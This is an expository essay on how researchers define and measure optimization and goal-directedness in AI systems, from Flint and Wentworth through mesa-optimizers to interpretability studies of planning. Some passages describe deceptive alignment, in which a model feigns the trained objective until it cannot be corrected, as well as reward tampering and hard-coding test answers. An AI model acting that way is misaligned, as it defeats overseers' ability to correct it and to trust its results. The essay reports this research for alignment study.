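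The new definition also excludes the bottle cap, an example from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A cap keeps water molecules in a small region, but the basin and the target set are the same, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Filan had also asked whether a man's liver optimizes his income, since he couldn't earn money without it. Flint thought this question had no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In his view, one can only say that the man and the economy around him form an optimizing system.

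Readers also found cases of optimization that the definition seems to wrongly exclude. An AI might want only to keep a chess set in its present position, and stop caring about it once someone moves a piece. Its basin is no larger than its target set, so it fails the test just as the bottle cap does. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because she would always prefer to go faster. A program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in one step never moves through a series of states that anyone could disturb.

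### Cooling metal and the choice of description

One commenter asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since its temperature evens out however unevenly it is heated, and does so again if one end is reheated. Flint had discussed a similar case, the universe moving towards maximum disorder. He replied that nearly all possible arrangements of the universe are disordered, so the target set takes up almost the whole basin. This reply also works for the bar if one counts the ways its atoms can share the heat, because nearly all of them make the temperature almost even. But it fails if one counts temperature profiles, because very few of those are flat.

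But counting arrangements of atoms excludes too much. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box, it gives off heat, and the number of microscopic arrangements the box might be in goes up. Another commenter concluded that, by this count, the target set of a closed physical system is never smaller than its basin. Including the mushroom and excluding the bar requires counting shapes for the mushroom and atoms for the bar, and the definition provides no rule for choosing between them.

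Describing a system in more detail can also make the basin as large as one likes. Suppose a program takes any of eight starting values to the same final value, which halves the number of possibilities three times. If the description also includes ten irrelevant switches that the program sets to zero at every step, there are 8,192 starting states and still only one final state, so the program appears to halve the possibilities thirteen times. The reader who raised this problem suggested using the simplest description of the system, but expected that observers would still disagree. Flint's definition therefore still depends on a baseline, because calling the target set "small" requires deciding how much each state counts.

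Mathematicians who study systems that change over time call such a target set an *attractor*, as Flint acknowledged, so his definition has roots in older mathematics as well as in the 2008 posts. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group led by Alex Altair, acknowledges that optimization has no accepted formal definition. The group is willing to call simple systems with attractors optimizers, though it considers agents the more interesting class. On this view, a system that reliably hits a small target and recovers from disturbances is an optimizer, even if it has no more of a goal than the metal bar does.

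### Maximizing utility by shortening a code

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, started from Yudkowsky's and Flint's accounts and tried to express optimization in terms of information theory. An efficient code gives short symbols to common things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" but four signals for "q". If a model M₂ gives an outcome x the probability P(x|M₂), the best code for that model uses −log₂ P(x|M₂) bits for x. If the outcomes really follow another distribution, M₁, the average length is

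L = −Σ P(x|M₁) log₂ P(x|M₂)

An optimizer, in Wentworth's sense, changes M₁ so as to make L smaller. To show that this is the same as maximizing expected utility, he turned the utility function u into a model by giving outcomes with higher utility a higher probability:

P(x|M₂) = 2^(u(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^(u(x)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of P(x|M₂) is then u(x) − log₂ Z, and so

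L = log₂ Z − (expected utility under M₁)

Since Z doesn't depend on what the optimizer does, each additional unit of expected utility makes the average code one bit shorter.

In the earlier example, the three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, so the model gives them probabilities of 4, 32 and 64 percent, and their codes take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. A random draw needs 2.31 bits on average. An action that guarantees a utility of 3 needs 1.64 bits, which is 0.67 fewer, and it also raises expected utility by 0.67.

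Because of this exact match, the number of bits depends on the scale of the utilities, as MacDermott and his co-authors observed. Here, doubling the utilities would raise the saving to 1.33 bits. Wentworth had pointed out that every utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for each way of scaling it, but he didn't present his result as a measure for comparing optimizers.

What he hoped to gain was a clearer meaning for utility functions. L equals the entropy of M₁ plus the KL divergence of M₁ from M₂, so an optimizer makes the world more predictable, or more like the model, or both. The example shows how these two parts trade off:

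| Distribution of outcomes | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence from the model | Average code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.33 | 1.58 bits | 0.73 bits | 2.31 bits |
| Certain 3 | 3 | 0 bits | 1.64 bits | 1.64 bits |
| Exactly as in the model | 3.52 | 1.12 bits | 0 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Certain 4 | 4 | 0 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits |

Wentworth describes an optimizer as making the world resemble a model. As a commenter noticed, a utility maximizer that can choose freely instead makes the best outcome certain. Wentworth's description is exact only when entropy is fixed, but he showed that we can always arrange this by redescribing the problem. For instance, if an agent chooses between tossing a coin and rolling a die, we can pretend that both always happen and that the agent only chooses which result to use. The entropy of the coin and the die together is then the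 same whatever the agent chooses.

Another commenter imagined a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes, and ten heavy rocks. There are about 17 trillion ways to place the rocks, so filling exactly the bottom row or exactly the top row narrows the possibilities by about 44 bits. Filling the top row takes much more energy, though. Wentworth answered that energy matters because one could use it for something else, so a description of the whole world would include the energy used. That may be right in principle, but then one can't assess the placement of the rocks without considering everything else the energy could have been used for.

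Wentworth explained in the comments that M₁ is an observer's description of the world and M₂ describes where the world is heading. M₂ is not something the optimizer believes or stores, and there need not be a separate optimizer. The equivalence therefore gives no evidence about what is inside a system. As Wentworth suspected, it isn't wholly new. MacDermott pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory treats action as a way of making one's predictions come true, had already converted utilities into probabilities in the same way.

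### Optimization at a distance

Hanson's objection that some preference fits any behaviour applies even to a rock, which we could say "wants" to do whatever it does. In 2022 Wentworth proposed looking only for optimization of things "far away", meaning things separated from the system by many intermediate steps in a diagram of causes and effects. For example, a person planning a party makes phone calls that affect it through a long series of events, while a rock in the corner has little effect on the rest of the room.

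An agent's exact boundary also matters less at a distance. Air molecules constantly hit a driver's skin, but hardly any of these collisions affect anything far away, except through summaries such as temperature and pressure. If only effects that survive over a distance count as actions, drawing the boundary around the driver or around her car picks out the same agent.

Wentworth also proved that bits of optimization, measured as KL divergence from the unoptimized distribution, can't increase with distance, so a system that controls something distant must control its own outputs at least as well. For example, if a lever would otherwise be up or down with equal probability, someone who always puts it up exerts one bit of optimization. If each later step in a chain copies the position correctly 90 percent of the time, 0.53 bits are left after one step and 0.32 after two.

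A commenter objected that the difficult part is recognizing an agent that isn't very good at getting what it wants, not telling a rock from a person. Large inanimate objects are also a problem, because some of them, such as black holes, have reliable effects far away. A reader of Flint's essay had asked whether a huge black hole turns its galaxy into an optimizing system.

### How much a controller has to see

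Wentworth hoped to prove that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. In a comment on his 2021 post, Thomas Kwa noted that Wentworth had not yet done so, and offered $5,000 to the first person to find a precise statement and prove it. One of the few results in this direction is older than the 2008 posts and comes from physics and control theory. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd drew on Shannon's work and on the literature about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that creates order by observing molecules. They gave a fuller treatment in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

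Their theorem compares controllers that observe a system with controllers that don't. A throttle or a hand brake is of the second kind, since it does the same thing whatever state the vehicle is in. Let X be the state before the controller acts and A its action. The *mutual information* I(X;A) is how many bits one learns about X, on average, from seeing A. For a blind controller it is zero. If ΔH is the amount by which a controller reduces the entropy of the state, then

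ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of reduction beyond that requires at least one bit of information about the state.

The smallest example is a single switch that starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is one bit. Suppose the controller can only keep the switch as it is or flip it. A blind controller cannot reduce the entropy, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely whether or not it flips the switch. It cannot reduce the entropy of any other starting distribution either, so ΔH_blind is zero. A controller that senses the switch's position can keep every 1 and flip every 0. This removes the whole bit of entropy, so by the theorem the controller must have one bit of information. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the switch ends at 1 only 90 percent of the time.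 This removes 0.53 bits of entropy, and the controller's actions carry the same amount of information about the switch.

If a third action, "set to 1", is added, a blind controller can use it every time and remove the whole bit. ΔH_blind rises to one bit, so the theorem no longer requires the controller to know anything. Controllers that look at the switch and controllers that don't can both leave it at 1 every time, so the result doesn't show whether a controller looked. Steering alone therefore doesn't show that a system has a model of the world, or even a sensor. One also has to know which actions were available and how much a blind system could have done with them.

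Having information does not guarantee a reduction in entropy either. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random. It prints 00000 if a player enters the same string, and otherwise prints its own string. A player who sees the computer's string and always enters it with every digit flipped has all five bits of information but does not reduce the entropy of the output.

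In the same game, a player who sees the first four digits and guesses that the last is 1 lowers the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit, even from the most favourable starting distribution, so the theorem guarantees that the sighted player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although that player actually has four. If the computer uses only strings that end in 1, the sighted player always guesses correctly and removes four bits, which raises the guarantee to three. An observer can therefore learn more by varying the circumstances than by watching a system in a single setting.

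An agent can also produce a low-entropy result without succeeding. Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent must go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. An agent that always gets this right knows about the weather, while a blind agent that always stays at home always fails. Both results have zero entropy, so Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can't establish that the successful agent knows anything. A 2026 fellow of Dovetail's research programme proved a similar theorem about how close the results come to a chosen goal distribution. For an agent that never fails at this task, it gives the correct figure of at least one bit of information about the weather.

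Simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work. If we can choose the most favourable starting state for the blind controller, we can choose, for example, one where the password to a lock is the one it always types. No controller can do better than that, so the comparison never shows that any information was necessary.

### What an optimal policy reveals

Touchette and Lloyd considered a single action. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, studied agents that act repeatedly and asked how much an observer learns about how the world works from watching an optimal agent. Suppose yellow boxes always contain cheese and blue boxes never do. An observer who knows that a mouse always finds the cheese can learn which color contains it by watching which boxes the mouse opens.

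Their world has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. Each action leads to the various states with certain probabilities, which the observer doesn't know and treats as equally likely to take any values. The agent always sees which state it is in and follows a fixed policy, a table with one action for each state. There are mⁿ such tables. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns a world where one table is best into a world where another is, so each table is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties occur, but they have a probability of zero. Learning which table is best therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ, which gives the observer

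log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits

For ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits. The result holds for any reward that varies with the state, whether the agent maximizes average reward, discounted reward or, under some conditions, total reward over a limited time.

Harwood and colleagues measured the information a policy gives about the available actions. Their result is consistent with the example of the switch, where a controller that always chooses "set to 1" needs no information about the switch's current position. Its policy still gives information about the actions, namely that "set to 1" works.

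A world with ten states and four actions has 360 independent probabilities, and 20 bits narrow them down very little. Earlier work by Jonathan Richens and colleagues came closer to a full model by considering agents that succeed at a very wide range of goals. Such an agent might choose, for example, between a task that requires a certain transition to succeed at least 30 times in 100 attempts and one that requires fewer than 30 successes. How its choice changes as that number varies shows roughly how likely it thinks the transition is. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* (2026) lists a talk by Santiago Cifuentes that extends this result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their world.

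Harwood and colleagues need only one goal, but they assume a perfect policy, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is competent but imperfect. The observer also has to know what the agent is maximizing, so the theorem can't be used to discover a goal. And 20 bits is just the amount needed to record one of four actions for each of ten states. A table that an engineer worked out in advance contains as much information about the world as the policy of an agent that learned by exploring it, though a machine that follows the table only looks up each action.

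## Optimizers defined by the search they run inside

A machine that looks up its actions in a table can behave exactly like one that works them out as it goes. In 2018 Daniel Filan argued that a good definition of optimization should distinguish between them. He worried that someone might train a neural network to earn rewards without realizing that the network had begun to optimize for something slightly different. He wanted a definition that would let people detect this by inspecting the network before running it.

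### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

Filan argued against definitions that compare the world with a system to the world without it. Under these definitions, a system optimizes for something if there is much more of that thing than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap qualifies because the water would evaporate or spill without it, but only the cap's designer searched for a way to keep the water in.

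Under Yudkowsky's simplicity condition, a system counts as an optimizer only if no description without goals is better. This can exclude a bottle cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" predicts everything it does. Filan was uneasy about relying on this condition. Some programs plainly run an optimization algorithm and are still easy to predict from their code, and he didn't see why understanding a program should stop it from being an optimizer.

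His own liver was a harder case. He would earn nothing without it, but hardly anything it could do differently would make him much richer. The simplicity condition doesn't clearly help, because "it maximizes his bank balance" is a shorter description than an account of the liver's chemistry. One reader suggested that the liver affects the balance only through his health, so health is the better candidate for its goal. Another wanted to require that a system sense what it optimizes, and a liver responds to blood, not to a bank balance. This requirement already concerns how the system works instead of its results.

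Filan later found the reverse case, an optimizer that fails the test. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. His side would be more likely to win without him, so by this test he seems to be optimizing to lose. If Shin would win 99 percent of the time, a win by Filan scores only 0.01 bits on the 2008 formula. Someone replied that a player who wanted his side to win would have let Shin play, so perhaps Filan's goal is to win by himself, but admitted that this is a strange conclusion about a player who doesn't know Shin is there.

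### Trying out candidates and acting once

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argued that the word "optimizer" covered two different things, selection and control. A selection process generates candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best, as in best-of-16 sampling or the training of a neural network. A controller acts in the world and gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies, but it can't try several routes and then choose one.

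Selection has an obvious baseline for measurement, because one can compare the winner with the other candidates. In control, the alternatives never happen, so somebody has to decide what they would have been.

Many controllers don't select anything. A thermostat corrects the temperature by a fixed rule, and Demski saw plants as very complex thermostats with no explicit target. A missile may track its target's position and still calculate its course from a formula. A chess program, by contrast, controls a real game by selecting among many imagined moves. Demski considered this the best known way to build a powerful controller, but moves that are excellent according to the program's own model of the game may still turn out badly on the board.

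Selection and control are also often nested. Natural selection produced the plants, and a clever search algorithm has to control which candidate it tests next, because every test takes time. Demski ended up unsure whether he had found two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system.

### Mesa-optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reused Filan's bottle cap example and offered the kind of definition he had wanted. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training algorithms qualify because they search through possible settings of a network for ones that perform well. The trained network usually doesn't qualify. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors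 because training selected it, much as a cap fits a bottle because a designer chose its shape.

Training might produce a network that searches, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, because "mesa" had been proposed as the opposite of "meta". Its *mesa-objective* is what it searches for, while the *base objective* is what the training algorithm uses to compare networks. They cite Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* and, like him, count optimization power in halvings, but they halve a space of policies (rules for how to act) instead of a space of outcomes.

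They argued that search becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. Suppose a network will face N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization in total. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of them, and training has to spread the rest over all N tasks. Each task then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

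bits. The x is not divided by N, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever task it is facing. To see the effect, suppose that P is 10,000 and that f(x) is x²:

| Kinds of task | Bits per task without search | Best amount of search | Bits per task with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 bits | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 bits | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 bits | 100 |

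In what Hubinger and colleagues called a toy model, search is hardly worth building for ten kinds of task, but for a thousand it is best to devote the whole budget to it. The model's most doubtful assumption is that nothing learned for one task helps with another. Real tasks overlap, so ready-made rules work for more of them than the model assumes.

Search can also be a compact way of storing a complicated policy. A program that solves any maze is shorter than a full set of directions through one long maze. Training that favours simple networks might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it only used one maze. Other pressures work against search. Most training methods improve a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless. A limit on running time also favours rules of thumb over search.

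A mesa-optimizer's objective could differ from the base objective because training compares networks only by their outputs, not by the processes that produce them. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and all the doors in its training mazes are red. Seeking doors and seeking red things then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things will go to those objects instead of the doors, though it may still navigate skilfully.

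Hubinger and colleagues expected such substitutes to be common, because they are often easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. A substitute can also fail when a system becomes more capable. A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist will clean well while it mistakenly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, but may stop once it learns otherwise. The case that worried them most was *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer knows that training would change its objective and behaves in the way training rewards until nobody can correct it.

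On his podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger why the definition depends on the network's internals when training mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger answered that a network with an objective and a network with a bundle of rules can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on its built-in biases, such as a bias towards simple networks. Nobody can estimate how simple a searching network is without first describing its internal structure.

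The red-door example doesn't require search. An agent that turns towards the nearest patch of red could fail in the same way. Demski similarly complained that the definition leaves out powerful controllers. A system that works like a very capable plant might push the world towards something harmful without searching, though it wouldn't explicitly plan to deceive anyone. Search doesn't guarantee a lasting goal either. A route planner searches for a route to whatever destination its user types in. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to expect a coherent objective, but admitted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

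### What reward does

Alex Turner, whose theorems about power came up earlier, argued in 2022 that reward is not in general what a trained agent optimizes. Many people had assumed that a clever enough agent would pursue the reward signal for its own sake and perhaps seize control of it. Turner described reward as something that changes the network by strengthening the calculations that came before it. If a robot receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens calculations like "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up", which need not involve reward.

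Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally hard for whatever always goes along with reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people pursue other things. Hubinger and colleagues had used the same comparison and also denied that a network must adopt its training objective. But Turner's account doesn't need one objective guiding a search, since reward might build up many separate habits and concerns.

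*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner had limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is optimizing for predicted reward. Some of the dispute is about wording, because "the agent maximizes reward" can describe either the training algorithm or the network it produces.

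Turner later gave up his argument that a network couldn't begin to seek reward early in training because it would have no concept of reward yet. Language models learn the concept from text before they are trained with rewards, so that training could strengthen reward-seeking that is already there. He still thought the evidence favored his view, and pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He also distinguished seeking reward from cheating. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution, but seeking reward is only one possible motive.

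### Language models as simulators

Another objection from 2022 was specific to language models. "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared a model trained only to predict text to a set of physical laws, which govern what happens in a simulated world without favoring any outcome. Such a model can continue a story about a murderer or a saint, and the goals belong to the character, not to the model. Changing the prompt leads to a quite different outcome, whereas a Go program plays to win from any position.

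This description fits a model after its initial training better than it fits the assistants and agents that developers make from one, because further training with rewards favours particular results. A goal that belongs only to a character can also have real effects if the character's words operate a computer. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that predicting people well may require machinery for reasoning about optimization, which a network could then reuse for optimizing. Since 2024, several groups have investigated whether networks contain such machinery.

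### Look-ahead in a chess network

Two techniques recur in this work. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. In *activation patching*, researchers copy part of the activity from one run of the network into another and see whether the output changes.

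The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied only the network, which processes a position once, in 15 layers, and proposes a move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each has a best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

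The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues slightly changed each position, for example by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity into the original run one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square where the player would move after the immediate move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50 to about 37 percent. A probe could identify the player's move after the immediate one with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random settings.

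So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), by Diogo Cruz, found that the network also encodes the opponent's moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that it uses them.

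The same network sometimes finds the right move and then doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the right move at an intermediate layer but didn't choose it at the final output. About 46 percent of these end in checkmate. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safe play, while 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When they adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

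The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. The network learns to imitate the moves that the search program explores most, and on these puzzles the program spends an average of 93 percent of its search on the right move. The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 percent of the puzzles, that estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. Researchers get these estimates by showing the network both positions, so the network may not have them when it chooses a move. Even so, it has some of the parts that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, but other tendencies can override them, so it doesn't simply search and then pick whatever scores best.

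### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. Since the player can't pull boxes, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game from rewards, without any built-in model of what its moves do. They would call its behaviour planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

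For every square, Bush and colleagues used probes to read the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These directions formed paths from boxes to targets. The network extended several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the player by changing the plan inside the network.

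*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a similar network, found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks the player in circles, which gives it time to compute more before it pushes a box. Training encourages this because the extra time helps the network solve levels.

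Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each the size of the level. In 59 of them, high activity on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. Blocking these channels from carrying information from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Blocking the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent, while blocking 37 chosen at random from the 59 cut it by 41.3 percent.

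Learned filters extend each path one square at a time. When a path reaches a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow. Where paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers used this understanding to get the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 levels, to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the filters that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

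Of the networks discussed here, this one comes closest to a mesa-optimizer. It builds possible routes, drops the ones that fail and acts on what remains. Whether it represents an objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mechanism in which paths grow from the targets and compete based on how active they are. The mechanism does not score each finished plan by how well it would solve the level. A definition that requires an explicit objective might therefore exclude a network that clearly plans, while Demski's broader notion of control would include it.

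### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so rhyming is a convenient way to test whether they prepare for later words. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line ending in "rabbit". They found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote that line. When they changed this representation, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

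Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned that result into a two-part test. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Switching off the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying it fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

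The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the representation of one rhyming sound with that of another, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words before it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The models seem to begin the second line with little preparation, retrieve the sound of the first line's ending near the end of the second, and then find a word that fits.

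*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, before the second line began. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared up to 63 percent of the time, although with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 percent. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models use the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyme. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models plan the rhyme at the line break.

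None of these experiments shows a language model comparing several possible lines by an objective. The experiments also used much smaller models than the best of 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with size. They suspect that training models on the consequences of their own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, would create more pressure to plan. Lindsey and colleagues did find something that resembles a goal in Claude, since the model chose earlier words to suit a later one. But that goal lasts for one line of verse, and a different first line would have produced a different goal.

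## Goal-directedness measured from behaviour

Working out what happens inside a network is slow, so several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness from its behaviour. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer attributes a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and try to measure how much it helps. The result doesn't show whether the system searches. For example, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo responds to each position without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights does.

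### Reward in every possible environment

The oldest of these measures predates the 2008 posts, and it scores ability rather than the pursuit of a particular goal. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose verbal definition of intelligence Yudkowsky thought close to his own, presented a mathematical version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. The rewards never add up to more than 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

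Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 next.

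Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. A crude learner that just records which actions led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment.

No program can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description of something. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of descriptions. Legg and Hutter replied that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, the length of a translator between the languages, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But even ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes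 the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

A bigger limitation for studying goals is that the environment sets the goal through rewards, so a system that skilfully pursued a different goal would look incompetent.

### An agent or a device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining what a system does. A "device" description is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, while an "agent" description names a goal and derives the outputs from it. The device description is better for a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple.

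The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions give to the observed actions, averaged over all of them by their weights, and let G be the same for the agent descriptions. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules for choosing a move in each. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and took a shortest route to it, apart from random mistakes.

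Suppose a system that is already moving right takes ten more steps to the right through empty cells. Each step is the only best move for an agent that wants the red balloon and a mistake for an agent that wants a different one. The agent descriptions give this walk a probability of 1/44, which is 1/4 for wanting the red balloon out of four, times 1/11 for making ten correct moves when the observer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes. The device descriptions give it 1/286, so the probability that the system is an agent is 87 percent. This result also depends on the observer's list of goals. With a hundred possible goals instead of four, the agent descriptions would give the walk only 1/1,100, and the probability that the system is an agent would be 21 percent.

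In the tests, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent explanation for a system that ran in circles. The agent explanation was about 940 times more probable for a system that went straight to a balloon. It was about 98,000 times more probable for one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a reactive rule would hardly ever reach that balloon, even by a wasteful route.

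Another system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation was much more probable if the observer allowed agents to change goals. Otherwise, the device explanation was more probable. A system can therefore have a high probability of being an agent even if it keeps a goal for only part of the walk.

For a system that took 100 random steps, the device explanation had a probability of 92 percent. But both explanations predicted these steps slightly worse than blind guessing, so the figure only means that the device explanation was less bad than the other.

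Orseau and colleagues also considered counting every computer program as a possible device, giving shorter programs more weight. One of those programs can take any goal and work out the actions that serve it. Adding this program to an agent description turns it into a device description that is longer by a fixed amount, so the evidence for an agent could never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watched. One remedy they suggested was to penalize programs for their running time.

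### Kosoy's version of optimization power

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, proposed a measure that looks for the goal itself. It asks how complicated a policy has to be to serve some goal as well as the observed policy does, and then subtracts the cost of describing that goal:

g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(U) − D

C measures complexity in bits, U is the utility function that the observer attributes to the system, and D is the KL divergence between a standard set of starting beliefs and the beliefs the observer attributes to the system. The system's score is the highest value of g across all choices of goal and beliefs.

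Subtracting the complexity of the goal from that of the policy answers Hanson's objection that any behaviour fits some preference. It takes about 30 bits to describe a wish for one jumbled sequence of thirty coin tosses, and about 30 to describe the simplest policy that produces it, so the difference is about zero. The difference is larger for winning at chess, because the rules are short but a fast program that plays well is long. Complexity has to include running time, since a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game if it had long enough.

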